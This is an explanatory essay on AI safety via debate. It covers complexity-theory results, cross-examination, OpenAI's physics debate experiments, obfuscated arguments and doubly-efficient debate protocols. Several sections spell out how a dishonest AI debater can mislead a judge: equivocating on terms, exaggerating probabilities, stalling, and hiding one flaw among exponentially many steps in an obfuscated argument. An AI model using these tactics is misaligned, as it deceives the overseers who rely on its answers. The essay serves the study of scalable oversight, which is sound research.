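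Using coin tosses instead of Bob removes the need for an opponent who knows the number of primes in every range, but it requires the verifier to evaluate the rewritten claim at points that have no meaning in the original problem. The verifier can't do this when the judge is a black box, such as a person whose judgement nobody can write down as a formula. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on how H works internally, so it still holds for a black-box judge.

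In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games in which two provers compete before a referee who can toss coins and question each of them in private. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, by Gutoski and Watrous, recounts that such games with polynomially many turns decide exactly the problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Feige and Kilian proved that the games can decide every problem in EXP, and Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved that they can decide no others. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger, so a judge seems to be able to decide more problems when each side doesn't hear everything.

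### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have a lot to read. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements judged by a person who can follow only three at a time. They pointed out that the theorem still holds under this restriction, much as a spectator can check a game of Go one move at a time.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest number of bits that a judge has to inspect. Its method adds a stage to the debate in which Alice writes out every step of the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict, as a circuit of logic gates. Bob either accepts what she has written or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of m gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for its output and two inputs. The judge therefore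 reads about 23 bits for a verdict that takes a million gates to compute.

Debate can decide any problem in PSPACE with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed hint for each question length.) No method can do much better, because the judge needs at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of the question. The result is encouraging about how much human time debate would need, but bits are a poor measure of that time. Checking a logic gate takes no thought, while the one step left for a human judge might require difficult judgement.

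Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their method cross-examination, but in most writing on debate the term has a meaning closer to its use in a courtroom.

### Cross-examination and NEXP

Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can search the possible transcripts one by one, and no transcript can be longer than the judge can read. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a practical version of this limit, which they encountered at OpenAI in late 2019 when they had people debate tricky physics problems. Some concepts needed more text to define than the debate allowed, and dishonest debaters exploited the vagueness. In a debate about the water displaced by a melting iceberg, one debater counted the air bubble inside as part of "the iceberg" or not, depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

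Their simplest example is again about primes. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, her second count is true but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, her ranges don't overlap but the second count is false. Bob has to attack either the second count or the way she combines the two, and Alice can then choose whichever meaning defeats him.

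Under cross-examination, Bob may question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the statement. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to Bob's attack. In this case it replied that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10, and Bob attacked the count. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask the same question around ten times and show the judge any one of the answers, which also exposes a debater whose copies disagree. With a language model, this only requires running the model again with part of the debate removed from its context. It is harder with people, and one suggestion was to use teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room.

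With cross-examination, debate can in theory decide every problem in NEXP, rather than only those in PSPACE. NEXP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. Suppose a short program describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points by computing, for any two of them, whether they are linked. Alice claims that every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. The full colouring is too long for her to write down, but she can give the colour of any one point, which can be identified by a 100-bit number.

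Without cross-examination, Bob's questions can't test Alice's claim that a valid colouring exists. If he asks her about two linked points, she can say "red" for the first and "green" for the second whether or not the claim is true. If he instead asks two separate copies of Alice for one colour each, neither copy knows what the other was asked, so both have to answer from a colouring fixed in advance. When no valid colouring exists, any fixed colouring gives some pair of linked points the same colour. Bob names that pair, and the judge only has to compare two answers, even though the full colouring is a proof too long for anyone to read.

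Bob must know which pair to name, and this is even harder than counting primes. Alice's colouring might fail on only one link out of an astronomical number, and if Bob picked links at random, he would almost never find it. Barnes and colleagues therefore assume that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows whatever the other knows, including how the other would answer any question.

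They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent but perfectly predictable to its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same throw. A team that always makes the same throw loses to opponents who expect it, and teammates who randomise separately often fail to match. The minimax theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium here because it assumes that a player can randomise over complete plans, which copies with no shared secret cannot do. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, has neither cross-examination nor counterarguments, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists restoring them as an open problem.

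### What the theorem assumes

In Theorem 1, the designer chooses the judge. For each problem in PSPACE, the proof constructs an algorithm H that, when used as the judge, makes the debate produce the correct answer. Developers who train AI systems cannot design human judges, and the theorem does not imply that a person's judgement is a suitable H for the questions those developers care about.

The chosen judge also never makes a mistake, and the halving argument depends heavily on this. Many people would guess that 91 is prime. A judge who did so would declare Alice the winner and accept her false claim that there are 26 primes up to 100. Even if a judge misjudged only one number in a million, there would be about 10²⁴ such numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. Because the debate comes down to a single check, Alice would need to find just one of them and claim it as her extra prime.

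The theorem also assumes that the debaters play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares several training schemes by the hardest class of problems each can reach. A scheme reaches a class if an optimal trained model would answer problems in that class correctly, whether or not a person could confirm the answers. One commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that efficiently solves problems outside P, so no physical machine can play these games optimally. On this view, arguments about optimal play prove nothing about the safety of any system that developers could train. Another replied that results about the ideal case still provide some evidence, just as we trust a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computation.

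The second commenter also doubted that the complexity classes should be taken literally. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the question, while people and computers can do only a fixed amount of computation. This seems right, and it makes the theorem more useful as a guide to the structure of debates than as a measure of what a human judge can supervise. Irving and colleagues themselves called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded only that, in principle, the judge's feedback need not limit what a system can do.

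Finally, the theorem is about the value of the game, meaning which side can force a win. It doesn't describe how either side would learn to do so, or how honest the debaters would be if they played well but not perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". They knew of no theory to explain why self-play should settle on optimal play, and relied on its success in Go, chess and shogi.

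## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but the debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments of 2019 and 2020 were people, arguing before judges who knew little physics. Whenever the dishonest side won, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues worked out how and changed the rules to prevent it. This fixed several weaknesses, but not the last one, obfuscated arguments.

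### Physics questions before lay judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader must work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same. One debater argued honestly throughout for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that attentive laypeople often got wrong but the debaters could answer reliably. They also wanted the debaters to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody on the team could easily explain what videos showed happening.

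Judges were meant to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The first judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and they tended to rush. But even very smart and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reliably reach the right answer. The team concluded that the rules themselves needed work.

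For later experiments, Barnes and Christiano screened the judges they recruited online. A judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them. A separate person, who never saw the debate, clarified ambiguous problems for the debaters.

### Repairs to the rules

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and a debater in trouble could avoid the point. In a debate about melting ice, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and then asked its own question. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with a few short claims and objected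 to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

This let a dishonest debater make claims that were all true but together suggested something false. The honest debater then had no single claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer is better in light of the claims made so far, so that the honest debater could attack the inference. They used cross-examination to counter ambiguous wording.

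Dishonest debaters could also keep the debate from ending. If a randomly chosen debater picks the next point to pursue, a dishonest debater can raise the same question whenever their turn comes up, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. Under the revised rules, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP in April 2021, Barnes explained why this favours honesty. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, reach it, and win back more than they lost, while a dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find. The revised rule therefore assumes that the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

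Barnes and Christiano also had to change what they rewarded, because training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the claim is true, the higher figure looks like the better answer, so the judge prefers the dishonest debater 98% of the time.

The team replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, a score that is highest on average for a debater who reports their real belief. The score measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. One way to write it is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two debaters gave to that outcome.

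| | How often | Score for saying 99.99% against 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 98% | ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ +0.02 |
| Claim is false | 2% | ln(0.0001/0.02) ≈ −5.30 |
| Average | | ≈ −0.09 |

The dishonest debater still wins 98 times in 100, but gains so little each time that the two losses far outweigh the 98 wins combined. The honest debater's score is the negative of the dishonest debater's, so the game remains zero-sum.

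Suppose Alice argues from two claims, A and B, and Bob knows that one of them is false but not which. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow that both might be true. Barnes and Christiano let him judge each claim on the assumption that Alice's earlier claims are true, so he can express exactly what he knows by giving A a 50% chance and B, assuming A, a 0% chance. But the debate still has to continue with either A or B, and Bob can't tell which one would expose the flaw.

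### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

The team first met this difficulty in 2019, in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes was playing both sides. She believed that without friction the pipes must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing water has lower pressure. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and should therefore squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

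A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. But the rounds were meant to spare the judge from comparing two large arguments. Barnes and colleagues thought such comparisons were less likely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

The same thing can happen in the prime-counting game. Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly only in small ranges and rely on estimates for larger ones, but happen to know the true total for one large range. Alice overstates that total by eight and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the range, where it is too small to distinguish from estimation error. Bob knows her total is wrong but has to guess which half to challenge, and each guess leaves about half of the remaining excess out of the debate. After three rounds, the range in dispute contains about one extra prime on average, and after ten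 rounds the chance that it contains any is less than 1%. When they reach a range small enough to count, Alice's figure for it is almost certainly correct.

Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument obfuscated. It is a problem for debate because an honest argument can look the same to the judge.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
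| How fragile it is | A few flawed steps make it invalid | A few flawed steps would make it invalid |
| Size | Too large to find a flaw by searching | Too large to rule out a flaw by searching |
| What the challenger says | "There is a flaw somewhere" | "There is a flaw somewhere" |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

A further condition is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that any flaw would have been found. This may be because the claim is false, because the debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because the debater knows it only from an intuition built on many examples.

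Irving and others had recognised years earlier that perfect play might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose in debates held in ordinary language.

### The factors of RSA-2048

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors, but finding those factors is far harder.

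Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so in a slightly tidied version of the example she only has to rule out factors up to that point. She picks a number X such that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is as likely to be below X as above it. Then she makes two claims:

1. No prime below X divides RSA-2048.
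2. No prime between X and the square root divides it.

Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these is false. If he could always tell which, he could factor the number, because each correct choice would halve the range and after about a thousand choices only the factor would be left. If he guesses instead, he will almost certainly end up challenging a range that contains no factor.

Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, although AI has recently made factoring easier. Weis (2026) factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude in September 2026 and gives the factors in *RSA-896*. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* listed this as the public record on December 1 and estimated that the same method would need about 35 billion times as much work for RSA-2048. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that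 protects the internet, but did not name any algorithm. According to a Financial Times report summarised in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the findings do not break RSA-2048. The illustration therefore still works, and if someone did factor RSA-2048, a larger number that the debaters couldn't factor would serve as well.

Bob also has to defend his own answer. He says the test is reliable because some lemma is true and the lemma implies that the test is always right. Alice replies, just as Bob did to her argument, that one of these two steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

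Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and the proof that the test works is much easier to examine than the possible factors. If nobody can find a mistake in a short proof, that is good evidence that it has none, but failing to find the factors of a huge number is no evidence that it is prime. When Filan raised a similar point, Barnes agreed that the proof is "not going to be that long". A judge could therefore learn to reject arguments like Alice's. The worry is about arguments on other subjects, where the honest side has no short proof.

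### One false statement among many

Barnes and Christiano also construct an argument in formal logic that hides a single flaw among as many steps as Alice likes. In this argument, "P ⇒ Q" means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

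- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together they imply F, so they can't both be true. If A is true, claim (2) is false, and if A is false, claim (1) is false. To defend the two claims, Alice picks two more such statements, B and C, and splits each claim again:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Statements (1.1) and (1.2) imply claim (1), and (2.1) and (2.2) imply claim (2). Exactly one of these four statements is false, and which one depends on A, B and C.

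| A | The statement that matters next | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |

In the first row, A is false and B is true, so "B ⇒ A" is false. Statement (1.2) is then true because its premise is false. Both parts of claim (2) are true because A ⇒ F is true whenever A is false. If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each of the four leaves is the false one with probability ¼.

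The same step works at any depth. To defend a statement S, Alice picks an uncertain statement P and claims both P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S. If S is true, both claims are true. If S is false, exactly one claim is false: the first if P is true, the second if P is false. After k levels there are 2ᵏ leaves. If the original statement is false, exactly one leaf is false, and each leaf has a 1/2ᵏ chance of being that one. If Bob guesses at every split, he finds the false leaf on average once in 1,024 debates with ten levels, and less than once in a million with twenty.

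For the construction to work, Alice needs statements that sound relevant and that neither debater can settle. If Bob could find out whether A is true, and then whichever of B and C matters, he would reach the false leaf using one fact per level. The RSA argument has this structure, with "no prime below X divides the number" as A and "the number is prime" as F.

In ordinary language, Alice can follow a looser procedure. She looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge accepts it. She then defends the sub-claim in the same way, without ever needing to know where the flaw in her argument is. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true, or she has a collection of false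 assumptions from which she can easily argue for a false answer.

### Why honesty loses its advantage

An obfuscated argument makes lying easier than refuting the lie, the opposite of what Irving and colleagues had hoped. Alice makes one choice at each level, but Bob may have to search all 2ᵏ leaves. The payment for choosing where to go next now works against the honest side too, since Bob may pay at every level and find no flaw.

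The PSPACE theorem is still true. Bob has a winning strategy, which is to pick the false statement at every split. But he can't work out which statement is false, and a debater can only use strategies it can compute. He is sure that the argument fails somewhere, but he gives each step only a small chance of being the flawed one. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a long but correct argument.

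The judge then has no good rule for handling unexplained doubts. Suppose she sides with Alice with probability w when nobody has found a flaw in a long argument. If w is close to 1, obfuscated arguments win and soundness fails. If w is close to 0, honest arguments of the same size lose and completeness fails. At any value in between, Alice does equally well by lying and by telling the truth.

Checking one random leaf hardly changes this. With twenty levels, Alice wins with probability w if she is honest and w × (1 − 1/2²⁰) if she lies. Honesty raises her chance of winning by less than one in a million, so on questions like this, always lying would be part of an approximate equilibrium under almost any realistic tolerance.

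The problem also affects methods without opponents. In iterated amplification, a related proposal by Christiano, a system answers a hard question by splitting it into sub-questions for copies of a trained model. If the model can't answer some of them, the result may be wrong, and nobody can tell a wrong result from a good one without examining the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Would a judge notice?

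If obfuscated arguments had some recognisable feature, judges could reject them. They may differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but so do many honest arguments. An honest expert often reaches an answer by shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson can't check, and then has to construct a different, longer argument for the judge.

Length and fragility don't distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones either. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments about physics. One had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many of those claims could have undermined the whole argument. The final claims were also hard to judge. The two sides' largest disagreement was about 100% versus 96%, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. In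 another argument, after more than 20 claims, only one branch had reached a claim simple enough for a judge.

A reader of their post proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. A member of the team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would work. An expert may well find the argument suspicious, but the suspicion is hard to justify to the judge when it comes from having solved many problems and sensing that one approach tends to get messy. Barnes gave Filan an example from mechanics, where she might be wary of an argument about forces because arguments about energy are usually simpler. She had no such sense for quantum physics, and a lay judge may have none for any part of physics.

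Debaters would struggle to argue about the experience behind an intuition because, as Barnes pointed out, a trained model doesn't keep a record of how well a rule of thumb worked on each example. If it did, one debater could claim that the rule worked on both the first and second halves of the training data, and the other could challenge either claim. Debate is better suited to knowledge from explicit steps than to knowledge from patterns in data.

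The logical construction shows that obfuscated arguments can exist, but how easily a debater can produce a convincing one about an ordinary question is an empirical matter, and the evidence is informal. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they published trees for three of them. There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw other than checking every claim, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find it. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. The team had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that a debater could get good at producing them. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think this should necessarily convince other people.

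The team noted that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, while AI systems might be, so the experiments could understate the problem. They could also overstate it, because a dishonest debater in a free-text debate could already win by being vague or changing the subject, which made it hard to tell how much obfuscation contributed. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* still described obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for earlier work on provably correct debate.

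### From PSPACE to MA

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand. Each could then read the other's and quote any contradiction or unsupported statement. The team agreed that this works and said it was close to how they expected to run debates in practice. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write down, so it gives up much of the power that debate has under the PSPACE theorem.

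According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur), a smaller complexity class than debate could otherwise reach. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins, so he has a small chance of error. MA is like NP with a randomized checker, and many complexity theorists suspect that the two classes are the same. MA lies within Σ₂P, the class that debate reaches with just two statements.

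A polynomial-time debater can read or write only polynomially many steps. If the whole argument has polynomially many steps, Alice can write it out, and an AI model trained to imitate the judge can check every step. If the argument is exponentially long, nobody can check it all, and the debate is informative only if Bob can find a flaw, which he can't do in an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano present this reasoning as an analogy and don't prove a theorem about it.

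Researchers had hoped that an AI system would be able to compactly represent a problem whose solution takes exponentially many steps in human terms. The debaters could then unpack only the disputed parts for the judge. But an obfuscated argument can have a structure that these representations don't fit, so they may not help the debaters find the flaw.

Checking complete arguments would still be useful. An argument could be much longer than any person could read, as long as it was small compared with the computation used in training. But Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. They believe many important decisions depend on claims that experts can be confident of but can't prove in this way.

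Some very large arguments also avoid the problem. If an argument can reach a false conclusion only when many of its steps are wrong, Bob can find an error by checking steps at random. For example, if at least a tenth of the steps must be wrong, fifty random checks will find an error with a probability of at least 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, however long the argument is. The hard cases are arguments in which one wrong step among millions is enough to make the conclusion false. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes a related distinction. It rejects arguments that depend too delicately on their parts, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

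Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to supervise decisions that no small or robust argument can justify. One is to make AI systems' learned intuitions trustworthy without debating each case. The other is to restrict debate to arguments in which the debaters can reliably find any flaw.

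## Doubly-efficient debate: an honest debater with limited computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for debates in which an honest debater can always find the flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, released in November 2023 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, they limit the honest debater's computing power and work out which questions a debate can still settle.

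### What the honest debater may spend

Suppose that answering a question directly takes T steps. The researchers wanted rules under which the debater with the correct answer wins with little more than T steps of work, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", so which of them is honest depends on the correct answer. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power.

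The 2018 theorem put no limit on either debater's computation. An honest language model's winning strategy might therefore have been to search through every possible solution, which no real model could do. Limiting only the honest debater gives a precise meaning to the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the honest debater can win with little computation against any opponent, extra computation doesn't help a liar.

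The formal requirement sets a threshold c, above one half, for completeness and a threshold s, below one half, for soundness. When the answer is "yes", an honest Alice must convince the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. When the answer is "no", an honest Bob must ensure that Alice convinces the judge with probability at most s, whatever she does. The term "doubly-efficient" means that both the checking and the honest work must be efficient. It comes from work by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum on delegated computation, in which a customer with a slow computer checks the work of an untrusted fast one.

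### Human judgement as an oracle

In the model, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no query in one step. The task is a T-step procedure written in ordinary language, and some steps require a judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw.

When a debater, Alice or Bob, queries the oracle, the query represents a trained model predicting what a person would say, and nothing forces the model to report its prediction truthfully. A query from the judge represents asking a real person. Only the judge's queries take human time, so a debate can involve millions of predicted judgements and very few real ones.

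A result in complexity theory relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. Shamir's theorem, that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, does not relativise.

Suppose an oracle gives a random yes or no for each string of 100 bits, and the question is whether the number of yeses is odd. A machine with little memory can query all 2¹⁰⁰ strings, storing only whether the count so far is odd. A verifier with time for a billion queries misses almost all of them. If the oracle's answer changes on one string that the verifier never queries, the correct answer changes too, but the verifier's queries return the same results and the prover can send the same messages as before. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, used this example to prove that, for almost every oracle, some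 problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, in *Relativization*, report a similar failure for the PCP theorem, which shows how to write a proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. Without that failure, a judge might have been able to use the PCP theorem to spot-check one AI's work with no opponent.

Debate can settle the odd-or-even question by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting game. After 100 rounds the debaters disagree about a single string, and the judge asks the oracle about it. The second AI has to be an opponent, because Chang and colleagues' result also applies to proofs with several cooperating provers. This is the formal reason for having two competing debaters when human judgement is the final authority.

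People's judgements are not random, so these results don't rule out a single-prover method that works with people. But such a method would have to exploit some regularity in human judgement.

### Writing everything out and naming one error

Bob's part in the odd-or-even debate takes an enormous amount of computation, since he has to know the count for half of all the strings. If the whole task takes only T steps, the debate can be much simpler:

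1. Alice writes out a transcript of all T steps, including her predictions of human judgements.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

The researchers' main example is a long contract or law, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. He drafted state laws that gave him great power through a few key phrases, which the legislators who passed them did not notice. Training a model by having expert lawyers read every line of every draft would be far too expensive. In a debate, Bob would be a second drafter, as skilled as Moses, who looks for the key phrases.

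The judge checks a step against the earlier steps as Alice wrote them. Suppose that in step 12 Alice misreads a definition in the contract, and in step 40 she correctly infers from that reading that a later clause is harmless. Her conclusion in step 40 is false, but it follows from step 12, so Bob loses if he names step 40. He has to name step 12, which he can find by carrying out the procedure himself and stopping at the first place where his transcript differs from hers. If Alice's final answer is wrong, their transcripts must differ somewhere. If her whole transcript is correct, the judge will find nothing wrong with any step Bob names.

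The honest debater's work is proportional to T log T. The log T factor comes from tracking a position in the transcript, and is about 20 for a million steps. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one query to the oracle. This version is a form of cross-examination, because the judge reads only selected parts of what Alice wrote. Without cross-examination, the debaters can repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of the computation, as in the proof of the 2018 theorem, and the judge then has to read about log T snapshots of the computer's memory.

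| Rules | Honest debater's work | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Unlimited | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Repeated halving, S bits of memory | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Full transcript, uncertain judgements | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

(All entries leave out constant factors. K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small errors.)

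An obfuscated argument relies on steps that neither debater can evaluate. The full-transcript debate has no such steps, because both debaters can predict every human judgement and carry out every other step themselves. Even if Alice is much more powerful than Bob and chooses where to put an error, Bob has enough compute to check that step.

Because Alice can guarantee a win when the answer is "yes", she wins in every equilibrium. Her transcript must also be correct in every equilibrium, since any error would let Bob win some of the time. But, as in the toy game, an honest Alice leaves Bob with no reason to keep checking, and the researchers' plan still depends on his checking after training. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the debaters then continue without human judges, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

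### Proposing a plan as well as carrying it out

So far, someone has given Alice the procedure to follow. A user may instead want her to find a solution and argue for it. For this case, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* adds a first move in which Alice states her solution, which complexity theorists call a witness. The debate is then about a procedure for checking it.

For instance, a researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice proposes a way to review the literature and justifies it step by step. The procedure is to check each justification and then carry out the review by searching for studies, excluding those with clear flaws, keeping only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and running the statistics. Bob can object to any step, including those in Alice's justification.

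The theorem counts the work of defending a solution but not the work of finding it. If a good plan exists and Alice can't think of it, she may lose even though the correct answer is "yes". But if no good plan exists, Bob only has to find the flaw in the one she proposes.

With randomness allowed, these problems form a version of MA with human judgement as an oracle. Barnes and Christiano had argued that MA was the limit for debaters with polynomial time. The new protocol stays within that limit but reduces how much of the argument a person has to check, from all of it to a fixed number of judgements.

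### When people would give different answers

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. The researchers therefore also consider an oracle that answers each query as a randomly chosen person would. Alice now has to predict how many people would say "yes".

At each step, Alice states a probability that the answer is "yes". The debaters then draw the answer together, so that neither can choose it. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one debater picks uniformly at random. If it is no larger than Alice's probability, the answer is "yes". For example, if Alice states 0.75 and the debaters pick 0.6 and 0.9, the sum is 1.5, the result is 0.5, and the answer is "yes".

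Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability Alice gave. Suppose Alice said that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study, and Bob disputes this. The judge then asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob never objects, the last line of the transcript decides the debate.

This gives a dishonest Alice a new way to cheat. In a procedure of a million steps, she can shift every probability by one in a million. No feasible survey would detect any single shift, but together they might change the outcome. The theorem excludes procedures where this could happen by requiring them to be K-Lipschitz. For a procedure M, the human oracle O and any other oracle O′,

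|P(M says "yes" using O) − P(M says "yes" using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any query).

If all of Alice's shifts are too small to detect, the debate has the same result as running M honestly with a slightly different group of people. The condition ensures that this difference in people changes the outcome only a little.

The researchers illustrate the condition by contrasting two procedures. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each recorded answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The first procedure reports a randomly chosen person's answer, so it returns "yes" with a probability equal to the average. The errors change this probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, so K is about 1. The second procedure reports whether the number of yeses is odd. It will be wrong about 43% of the time, and its K is close to 1,000. The researchers argue that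 a procedure this fragile is hardly worth carrying out, because any real survey contains small errors. This seems reasonable for statistics, but less so for a contract, where misreading one clause can matter a lot.

Under these rules, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 98%. The number of human judgements is proportional to K², and K can be as large as T, so the protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a procedure of a million steps, that square root is 1,000.

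Even when K is small, the number of judgements is huge. In the paper's protocol, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln 100 answers about the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, this is about 20 million answers. The judge has to detect differences of about a sixth of a percentage point, while a poll of a thousand people can estimate a share only to within about three points. The number is "constant" only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked proof in Lean, confirms that the protocol is correct, measuring computation only by queries to the oracle. It uses different constants, which the researchers recommend trusting over the ones in the paper.

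### The price of a complete transcript

These guarantees apply only if Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. The 2018 theorem covered computations with exponentially many steps, which the new protocols do not cover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the method of writing everything out and naming one error in their 2026 result on how few bits a judge has to read. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and list the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

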